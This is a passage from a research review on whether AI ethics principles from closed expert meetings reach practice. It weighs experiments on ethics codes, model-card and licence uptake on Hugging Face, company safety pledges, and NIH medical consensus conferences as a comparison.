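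The outcome is also only a page on a website. A company that publishes principles to impress recruits has a reason to write them well but much less reason to enforce them, which is how Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling to begin. The 86 texts that Ahmed and Jia analysed were very similar and dealt mainly with privacy, transparency and fairness. Ahmed and Jia infer that companies borrowed from public organisations, but the similarity could have other causes, as with the guidelines published after Asilomar.

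They also describe a case in which staff pressure seems to have affected a company decision. In 2018, Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract that applied machine learning to drone images. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for another Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion, and cited a conflict with its new AI principles. The stated reason may not have been the main one, but the contract's size makes it less likely that Google withdrew only for appearances.

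Most practitioners have far less power than this. The scientists in the study have doctorates and several employers competing for them, so they are more like the people who attend closed meetings than like Ines. If she refused to run the agent without an approval step, her company could probably replace her within weeks. Upward influence may therefore explain why leading laboratories publish principles, but it explains little of what happens at a travel insurer.

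### Is "principle versus practice" the right description?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people work out what a principle means while they are building something. They consider it misleading to assume, as most of this research does, that a principle exists first and a company then applies it or fails to. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems against human trafficking, including police, company staff, researchers and people from organisations that support survivors. They chose this field because people in it are strongly committed to a social purpose, so a lack of concern could not easily explain the differences between them.

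Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the process into four parts that affect one another. People notice a concern, judge how much it matters, act on it as far as their position allows, and may build it into the software or the rules for using it. A concern can shrink or disappear at any point, and it often looks like a technical question. For instance, developers may train a system to find signs of trafficking in online escort adverts, but many of these signs also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. An investigator who wants leads and a support worker who fears wrongful accusations might choose different signs, although both want to protect people.

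The same thing happens at Ines's company. The £5,000 limit is meant to keep humans accountable where the stakes are highest, but it isn't neutral, because it equates high stakes with large sums. Refusing £400 to a traveller stranded without medicine may matter far more. If Ines noticed this and sent such claims to a colleague before the large ones, a researcher who counted only approvals above £5,000 would record a failure, even though her approach arguably fits the principle better than the limit does.

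This is a good objection to treating every departure from a written rule as neglect, but there can still be a gap between written rules and practice. If a company requires an employee to approve every large refusal, it either follows that rule or doesn't. Similarly, the director's failure to consult the fairness team didn't reflect a richer understanding of fairness. The idea of a gap works well for specific commitments but badly for broad principles, which are mostly what closed meetings produce.

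Do-Ngoc and Carmel's evidence shows that people interpret principles differently more clearly than it shows why. Their 14 interviewees came from several professions and kinds of organisation, so it is difficult to separate the influence of a profession from that of one person's history. Their setting is also unusual, and indifference may explain more at a company focused mainly on selling advertising.

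### Tracing a norm back to a meeting

Interviews can sometimes show whether a text has reached people beyond those who wrote it, as in one case from the interviews in financial services. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, published AI principles that were not formal regulation, and several banks adopted them. An executive whose bank had contributed to the text said that even junior business staff knew of the principles, though they didn't always know what the terms meant. So a voluntary text written with the help of selected companies can become known well below the executive level. But banks have good reason to read what their regulator publishes, and the Ditchley Foundation has no such authority over anyone.

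To show that Ines's approval step came from a closed meeting, a researcher would have to trace it backwards. Ines might name the manager who requested it, the manager might name a company policy, the policy's author might name a regulator's guidance, and the guidance's author might remember a meeting. Any of them could be wrong, because memories fade and people prefer to cite respectable sources. If each of the four answers had an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only about 41% of the time. Emails and dated drafts would help more than further interviews.

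It makes sense to start with a company that sent someone to the meeting, because its practitioners are closest to a person who attended. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, and Deng and colleagues name all three among the companies that researchers most need to study. Interviewers could ask engineers there where their current rules came from.

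## Experiments on whether reading a code changes decisions

Interviewers depend on people to explain correctly why they did something. Experiments with random assignment avoid this problem, but Deng and colleagues found that they are rare. None appears to have used a text from a closed expert meeting. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on a professional society's code, company codes and simple moral reminders.

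### The ACM code experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) on 63 third-year software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years of experience. The students earned extra course credit, and the researchers paid a survey company $4,000 to recruit the professionals.

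Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer and read one of two descriptions of it, assigned at random. The control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

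Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes (short written scenarios) by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". Seven vignettes came from questions that developers had posted on an online forum, and four from an older study of business students. The researchers favoured vignettes that had divided people in a pilot, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice. Some still produced little disagreement. For example, when the choice was between downloading company data to a personal hard drive and staying late at work, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late.

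The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked students' visits to the web page with the full code, and excluding two students who had barely looked at the material made no difference. They did not track the professionals, so some of them may have skimmed or ignored the code.

The experiment also measured awareness of a particular document, which is rare. Only 39 of the 105 professionals (37%) knew beforehand that the ACM had a code of ethics. The ACM is the largest computing society and has had a code since 1972, so a text from a closed meeting is unlikely to be much better known among practitioners.

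### The emissions vignette

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an official test. Participants chose whether to write such software. The published results label the two choices only A and B, but A must be writing the software. Of the 63 students, 19 recalled the scandal and none of them were willing to write the software, so at most 44 students were willing, but 47 chose B.

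| Group | Would write the software (A) | Unsure | Chose the alternative (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals in the control group | 21 of 56 (38%) | 3 | 32 |
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students in the control group | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3 | 24 |

The share of professionals willing to cheat the test was five percentage points higher among those who saw the code, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points lower to 24 points higher, so the code could have discouraged a fair number of people or no one.

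### How large an effect the experiment could detect

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose half of the control group would choose some action. With 49 people in one group and 56 in the other, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × (1/49 + 1/56)), or about 9.8 percentage points. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 27 points. A more exact calculation gives 26 points, because percentages vary less as they move away from 50%.

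That figure is for a single vignette. The researchers ran 11 tests on each sample and, like Baldwin and colleagues, corrected for the number of tests. If the code affected only one vignette, the difference among professionals would have had to be about 33 points to be detected after the correction. The student sample was even smaller and needed a difference of about 33 points before the correction.

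The largest difference among the professionals was in a vignette on intellectual property, where 71% of those shown the code chose action A, compared with 50% of the control group. This difference would have been significant if it had been the only test, but even if the code had no effect, 11 independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one such result.

The experiment therefore rules out only large effects, such as a code that changes the minds of a third of its readers in most situations. The researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group to detect a 10-point change reliably. They could also have made smaller effects easier to detect with the same participants by giving each person one score for all 11 vignettes, since small shifts in the same direction would have added up.

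Other accounts of the experiment often claim more than this. The title of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, says there is no effect, but in the text Murphy-Hill says only that the team was "unable to find any effect". In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) use the result to support their argument that ethical guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. They also misquote the study. The original sentence contrasts the finding with the code's "stated goal", which they change to "our stated objective", as if the researchers had hoped to show that the code worked.

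The control group had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the ACM code to such a statement. A control group that read nothing about ethics might have answered differently.

Participants also predicted what they would do in an imaginary job and did not describe their own work. Of the four stages of adoption, their answers are close to agreement but fall short even of reported adoption. The result is also a weak test of Davis's theory that a code helps engineers because they can rely on each other to keep it, since reading a code alone for a few minutes gives an engineer no reason to expect that colleagues will refuse too.

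### Students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble famous scandals might work better than a code.

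Remembering the scandal might have caused the refusals, but this finding isn't evidence that it did, because the researchers did not choose who remembered it. Students who follow the news may also be more conscientious, or may have taken a course that covered both the scandal and professional ethics. Students who recognised the story also knew how it had ended for Volkswagen and could easily guess which answer looked better. Some participants who didn't mention the scandal had probably heard of it, since only one of the 105 professionals brought it up.

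Some similar evidence comes from finance. Conroy and Emerson ran a survey during 18 months of news about corporate scandals and found that acceptance of the accounting tricks and insider trading described in vignettes gradually fell. But different people answered at different times, so the change may reflect who responded or other events during those months. Researchers could easily run a proper test by giving a random half of the participants a news report about Volkswagen and the other half a report of the same length about something else.

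### Studies of company codes

In *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, Cleek and Leonard (1998) gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that company codes did not influence their ethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on this one, and the two have similar weaknesses, including hypothetical decisions and fairly small samples.

Other research has found effects. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, combined results from 36 studies of company codes and of what companies do to support them. On average, people with a code were more ethical than those without one by 0.19 standard deviations in their judgements, 0.28 in what they said they would do and 0.20 in their behaviour.

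These effects are small. A difference of 0.28 standard deviations would raise the share of people making the ethical choice from 50% to about 61%. Even before the correction, the ACM experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a change of that size among the professionals on any one vignette. Its result is therefore compatible with Schell-Busey's average.

The average may well be too high, though. Only 27% of the studies assigned people to groups at random. Most of the others compared people at companies with and without codes, and the companies with codes may already have been better run. For example, *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior* (Adams, Tashchian and Shore, 2001) compared 465 people at companies with codes to 301 at companies without them, and found that the first group rated their managers and colleagues as more ethical. Some of those respondents may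 have assumed that a company with a code must be ethical. The 36 studies also don't include Cleek and Leonard's, and leaving out a null result tends to raise an average.

Schell-Busey also looked at enforcement, mostly using studies that varied whether a scenario mentioned a penalty. Enforcement appeared to improve people's stated intentions by 0.38 standard deviations, more than a code alone did. But this estimate rests on three results and its confidence interval just includes zero, so it only weakly supports the idea that a norm needs an employer or some other intermediary to enforce it.

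None of this applies directly to the ACM code, because Schell-Busey left out studies of professional codes.

### Moral reminders

A code might work by reminding people of their values just before they decide, even if it teaches them nothing new. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. On this theory, a well-timed reminder should reduce cheating.

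In the first experiment, 229 people searched a series of grids for two numbers in each that added up to exactly 10. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each grid they solved. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read at school. Half of each group could cheat because they kept the worksheet and reported only their score.

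Among participants who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Where cheating was impossible, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment at 25 laboratories, following a plan that the original researchers had approved, and did not reproduce the result. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people at 19 of the laboratories, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than those who listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so even the largest plausible reduction was a small fraction of the original 1.45.

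The replication is much stronger evidence than the ACM experiment because it rules out small effects as well as large ones. It makes it less likely that circulating a list of worthy aims changes behaviour just by bringing morality to mind. But a code can also give readers information they lack, such as whom to tell about a dangerous fault. The replication didn't test this, because the Ten Commandments contain no information about the number puzzles participants were given. It also didn't test a version that Ariely describes, in which students first signed a statement that the task fell under the "MIT honor code". Signing a promise about a particular task is more like accepting a professional code than recalling scripture is.

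### An experiment on what AI engineers built

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) judged about 400 machine learning engineers by their algorithms, which makes the experiment more relevant to measured adoption. Most were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers with nearly four years of experience on average. Each had to predict the mathematical ability of 20,000 people from the kind of information found in a job application.

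The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four main groups:

- The first received training data that did not represent the population properly, as often happens in practice.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the flaw.

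The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic, but it did little to reduce the systematic errors it was meant to prevent. This is discouraging for broad principles, because an engineer who reads that AI should be fair gets about as much information as the third group did.

The fourth group received more practical guidance, but most of its engineers didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the guidance reduced bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with. So even a text as specific as the Singapore principles on AI agents could fail if engineers find it hard to apply.

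Better data helped more than either text. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when the data were good. Engineers rarely choose their training data, so an employer that pays for representative data may do more for fairness than one that circulates principles.

### The gap since 2024

No one appears to have published a randomised replication of the ACM experiment with AI developers since 2024. This is unfortunate because engineers now hand much of their programming to AI agents, so they may act on a norm by giving it to an agent as an instruction.

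Some developers evidently pass on norms of a sort to their coding agents. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 files that developers use to instruct these agents and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Most of the statements were about people involved in developing the software, such as its maintainers, rather than the public. Gao did not test whether the agents followed the statements. The files would still be useful in an experiment, because they would show whether engineers who had read a norm included it in their instructions.

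### A test of whether the source matters

None of these experiments varied who had issued the norm. The closest evidence is a survey of 613 American management accountants, *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (Somers, 2001). Accountants saw less wrongdoing in organisations that had their own code, whereas professional codes made no difference. Neither kind made people more likely to report what they saw. This fits the view that employers matter most, but the two kinds of code may also have had different contents, and nobody assigned them at random. The effect of company codes in this study was so large that Schell-Busey counted it as an outlier.

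A better test would give engineers identical words and change only the name attached to them. For example, researchers could hire freelance engineers to build a small agent that settles travel claims, much like the one that Ines maintains. The instructions would include the sentence "A named person should approve any refusal that could seriously harm a customer." By lot, each engineer would read that it came from one of three sources, or would belong to one of three comparison groups:

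1. A closed meeting of AI experts.
2. A professional society.
3. The company that ordered the agent.
4. No named source.
5. No sentence at all.
6. The company again, with a warning that it will check for the approval step before paying.

Engineers in the first five groups would be told that their pay depends only on whether the agent settles routine claims correctly. Otherwise the company's name would carry an implied threat, and the researchers could not tell whether engineers respected the source or feared losing pay. Comparing the third and sixth groups would show how much the threat adds, and comparing the fourth and fifth would show the effect of the sentence without any name.

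The main outcome would be whether the finished agent refers harmful refusals to a person. Examiners could run every agent on the same claims without knowing which group its builder was in. They should include small claims with serious consequences, to identify engineers who had simply set a high cash limit.

The researchers should use real sources. They could ask a society, a company and the participants in a closed meeting to endorse the same sentence, so that each engineer reads a true statement about where it came from. This should be feasible because many bodies already call for human oversight.

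Afterwards, the engineers should say who issued the sentence and whether they thought that source had a fair claim to guide them. Weaver used similar measures, recall and perceived fairness, to test the design of company codes, and found that people saw a company's procedures as fairer when its code gave reasons for its rules. The main analysis should still include engineers who forgot the source, because those who remember may be more careful people and dropping the rest would undo the random assignment.

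The experiment would have to be large. If 30% of engineers add the approval step in one group and 40% in another, researchers need about 360 people per group to detect the difference reliably, or more than 2,100 in all. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 93 per group, or roughly 560 in all. If each engineer has to build a working agent, 560 engineers is probably the most that anyone would pay for.

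Davis's theory predicts that the professional society's name would produce the most compliance, at least among engineers who see themselves as members of a profession. The argument from participation predicts that the closed meeting's name would produce less compliance than that of a source in which engineers had a say. To test that more directly, researchers could add a group who read, truthfully, that the meeting had changed its draft after consulting working engineers. If that group complied no more than the group told only about the closed meeting, and the closed meeting's name produced as much compliance as the society's and the company's, the secrecy of the drafting would be a poor explanation for low adoption, and organisers would have more reason to work on getting engineers to read their texts.

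## What published models, papers and company records show

Experiments can isolate the effect of a text, but they mostly involve imaginary jobs or short paid tasks. Published models, conference papers and company documents come from real work, and researchers can count and date them without asking people to describe their own behaviour. No one appears to have used such records to track norms set in a closed expert meeting. The norms researchers have tracked this way came from academics, conference organisers, and negotiations between governments and companies.

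### Model cards

A model card is a standard summary of what an AI model does, how its developers trained it and where it is likely to fail. Nine researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, proposed the format in a 2019 conference paper that anyone could read, criticise or adapt. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, encourages developers to add a card but lets them publish a model without one.

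In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. They give the share as 44.2%, but these counts make it 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who used popular models could usually find one. Liang and colleagues then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

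| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they trained a model, which other engineers need to know to build on it. They usually left out the model's limitations, which matter more to the people it might harm.

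The 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how often developers wrote about it. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained text that model-building software had inserted automatically. Developers may have written the section in the other 97, or 0.3% of all cards.

Cards have become more common since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found them for 67% of 1.86 million models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found them for 66.4% of 3.03 million models in September 2026, so the share seems to have levelled off at about two-thirds. They checked only whether a card existed, not whether it was useful. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates as developers adapt one another's models.

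It is less clear whether developers now write more about limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models and reports that 16.7% have an entry for technical limitations, 9.8% for safety risks and 0.02% for energy consumption. The entries are from a structured inventory of each model's components, which may miss what a model card explains in prose. Popular models are probably better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

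Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched about 4.2 million cards, including those for datasets and applications, for references to the EU AI Act. They found 1,394, or 0.03%. Most of these cards claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to someone else, often in a sentence or two, without explaining how anyone had complied. Most AI developers in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues said they were at least somewhat familiar with the Act. Their answers may be accurate despite the few references in cards, because the Act places few duties on many of these models and a developer can follow a law without naming it. But developers who know of the Act may still misunderstand it. One claimed exemption because of a computing threshold that comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

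### Licences that restrict use

A behavioural-use licence lets people use a model but forbids certain purposes, such as harassment or disinformation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) presented such licences as a way to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. Researchers proposed the idea publicly, but whoever releases a model sets its licence terms, as Meta does for Llama. Developers who dislike the terms usually have to choose another model.

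Adoption of Responsible AI Licences looked fast at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that these licences, the most common type with behavioral use clauses, grew from 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024.

Much of this growth probably came from inherited licences. McDuff and colleagues attribute it to a few famous projects and the models derived from them. The open versions of these licences require anyone who adapts a model to keep the restrictions. If one team released an image generator under such a licence and 999 hobbyists each adapted it, a count of licences would show 1,000 adopters, but only the first team would have chosen the norm. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) finds that AI-specific licences cluster in certain kinds of task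 and suggests shared base models as a likely reason.

Some people clearly did choose the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. The developers had between 8 and 30 years of experience and had released high-profile projects, so they are more like the guests at a closed meeting than like Ines, the engineer at the travel insurer.

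By 2025 the share had halved to 12.1%, even though the count now included any licence with behavioural restrictions (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, which reports the figure, describes adoption as increasing. The number of models with such licences had risen, to about 79,000 if the percentage refers to the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, but the rest of the site had grown much faster.

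The same researchers ran a website on which developers could build a licence by adding restrictions of their own to ten compulsory ones. These licences are better evidence of deliberate choice, because developers had to fill in a form to create one rather than inheriting it. People made 308 in 14 months, excluding obvious tests. That number is only a rough guide, since other developers must have deliberately picked a ready-made licence and some who built their own may never have released anything, but it is far smaller than 79,000.

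Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as developers adapt models, sometimes contrary to the original terms. Some developers may have ignored those terms, and others may never have read them. Restrictions can also be easy to miss. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen models mostly have a permissive licence, but their cards don't mention a separate usage policy.

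Laufer and colleagues recorded each model's parent, the model it was derived from, so a researcher could use their data to separate restrictive licences that developers chose from those they inherited. The researcher would count only restrictive licences on models that have no parent or whose parent had a permissive licence. This count would still show only what developers asked of users, not whether users complied. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting violations are severely lacking.

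### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and effects on society. The chairs made this rule themselves and announced it publicly. They also had a power over researchers that the organisers of most closed meetings lack, because a researcher's career can depend on getting papers accepted.

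*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the instructions given to authors as sparse, though they did cover theoretical papers whose authors foresaw no effect on society.

*AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of that year's statements, found that privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up often, and that authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. They may have judged their work honestly, but they also want to promote their papers. One researcher told Baldwin and colleagues about reusing the same two sentences, and others probably do the same.

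The chairs did not allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. Removing data changes the research itself, so the review process had some effect beyond the statements, but on very few of the thousands of papers submitted.

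In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One item asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" without being rejected for it. This made the answers easier to count but much less informative. It is unclear how much the discussion in the papers themselves changed. A researcher could use the switch to test whether the rule had created a habit, by checking whether people who described harms in 2020 still did so in their 2021 papers, when they no longer had to.

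### Company pledges to governments

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unlike guests at a closed expert meeting, the companies made promises about their own conduct.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 items and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 52.5% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

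The first seven companies averaged 69% and the nine that joined later about 40%. This gap fits the argument from participation if the first companies had more influence on the text. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, and several later signatories don't mainly develop large models.

The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company can guard its model weights well without publishing how, and publishing too much could help thieves. Other items were too easy to get credit for. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which any company would do to sell a model. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the pledge changed.

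The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, include a promise that is easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks from its models, before the next summit in France. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 have published one. IBM and Samsung have published something related, and the other six have published nothing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) suggests the number of companies with a framework was still 12 in September 2026.

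Seoul can't account for all 12 frameworks, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such documents to September 2023. The frameworks also commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and many important promises were qualified by phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

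Companies have since weakened some of their promises. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% by a more lenient standard. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

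Legal requirements are now replacing voluntary commitments. The Institute notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This should lead to more frameworks, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking the commitments they publish.

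A company can keep a pledge without its engineers having heard of it. All 16 White House signatories got credit for joining a forum on AI risks because they belonged to a government consortium, which a company can join without telling its engineers. A policy team can also write a safety framework without involving engineers. Conversely, engineers could have read a pledge that their managers ignore. Researchers would have to survey staff to find out whether they know about a pledge.

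The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is even harder to check. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. They promise outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. It would be very difficult to prove that a company had refused testing where it was appropriate. The text also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it is weak. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments but still hadn't published a framework by June 2026.

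### Optional, default and required norms

These norms differ in who issued them and how much choice they leave people. A default falls between an optional norm and a required one, because people follow it unless they make the effort to opt out.

| Norm | Who issued it | Choice | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card for a model | Researchers, then Hugging Face | Optional | 66.4% of models |
| Card for an application | Researchers, then Hugging Face | Required | 99.5% of applications |
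| Environmental section of a card | Researchers, then Hugging Face | Optional, but a default in some software | 2.0% of cards, mostly automatic |
| Restrictive licence | Researchers and companies | Optional for a new model, often required for an adapted one | 12.1% of licensed models |
| White House commitments | US government and companies | Voluntary pledge | 52.5% of possible points |
| Safety framework | Governments and companies at Seoul | Voluntary pledge | 12 of 20 companies |

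The first two rows give the best evidence that requirements matter. Hugging Face hosts both models and applications and documents both with the same kind of file, but an application won't run without one. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted both in the same month and found a difference of 33 percentage points. The people who publish applications may differ from those who publish models, but probably not enough to explain the gap. But the requirement covers only some basic settings, so a file can satisfy it without mentioning any risks.

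Defaults can also matter more than persuasion. Software generated about 85% of the environmental sections, so a few programmers who built the reporting into their tools were responsible for more of them than everyone who had encouraged developers to write about the environment. The organisers of a closed meeting might get further by persuading the makers of one popular tool than by collecting thousands of signatures. But sections generated by default don't show whether the people who use the tool agree with the norm or have even noticed it.

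It is much harder to tell whether a norm's source affects its uptake. Model cards, the White House commitments and the Seoul frameworks came from very different groups, and all have an uptake of between half and two-thirds. These similar figures don't show that the source makes no difference, because one is a share of models, another of points and the third of companies.

The evidence favours the requirement as the explanation for uptake, mainly because the effect of the source remains untested. The source also matters in practice because it determines whether a requirement can be imposed. Hugging Face can stop an application from running and NeurIPS can reject a paper, but a closed meeting has no such power.

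### Completed forms and changed work

An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that a completed model card can mean little. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. In any count of model cards, these 42 would now look like successes, even though the models hadn't changed and their developers hadn't written the cards.

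The cards may still have helped, since a user who reads about a model's limitations can avoid using it where it is likely to fail. Developers might also notice and fix a problem while writing their own card. To show this happens, a researcher would need to find a change in the model or its data as well as in the description.

Such changes turn up occasionally. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a discussion in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the EU AI Act. They also wanted to simplify their range of models, so the Act may not have been decisive. But the owners cited a specific norm and described a real change, which is much better evidence than a claim of compliance. A researcher could search the same cards and discussions for the Asilomar AI Principles and the Dumfries House Principles, and check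 whether any developer who mentions them also changed a model.

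## Medical consensus conferences checked against patient records

Since the late 1970s, panels of medical experts have issued recommendations for doctors outside the panel, and researchers have compared some of those recommendations with patient records. Patient records are better evidence of practice than model cards, because they show which operation a surgeon performed or which test a doctor ordered, while a developer can complete a model card without changing the model. Medicine is therefore the closest measured comparison for closed AI meetings, though the evidence is about a comparable norm rather than an AI norm.

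### How the NIH ran its conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its Consensus Development Program in 1977 and had sponsored more than 100 conferences by 1993. According to Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, a planning committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the conference chair wrote the questions, chose the speakers and nominated the panel. Panels with equal numbers of advocates on each side tended to fall into unproductive argument, so NIH came to prefer "neutral" panels of people who had never published an opinion on the topic, and its staff searched the literature to check. Under the later rules in NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, a panel had 12 to 16 members, including practising health professionals, statisticians and representatives of the public. No member could have a financial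 or career interest in the topic.

The conferences were partly open. For a day and a half, speakers presented evidence to an audience of 200 to 1,100 people. The panel then wrote its statement in private, read the draft to the audience on the third day, and withdrew again to consider the comments. The panel fits the definition of a closed expert meeting, but doctors who were not on it could challenge speakers and ask for changes to the text, which uninvited engineers could not do at Asilomar or Dumfries House.

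Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, argued that the programme was still too insular. Its recommendations were meant for practising doctors, but NIH rarely involved their specialty societies in choosing topics, and outsiders had little influence on who joined the panel. Some panel chairs were doing research on the topic they were supposed to judge impartially. Baratz also cites a finding that panelists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. These complaints resemble Blue and Hogan's objections to Asilomar.

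The panels dealt mostly with technical matters, unlike the people who write AI principles. Of 84 questions put to them in the early 1980s, only five concerned economics, law or ethics.

### What the hospital records showed

*Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) reports the main findings of an evaluation of the programme by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The researchers reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state and compared their care with 12 recommendations from four panels, on breast cancer surgery, hormone receptor tests for breast cancer, caesarean births and coronary bypass surgery. The records covered the 24 months before each conference and 13 to 24 months after it. The conferences were moderately successful in reaching the right doctors but mostly failed to change what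 those doctors did.

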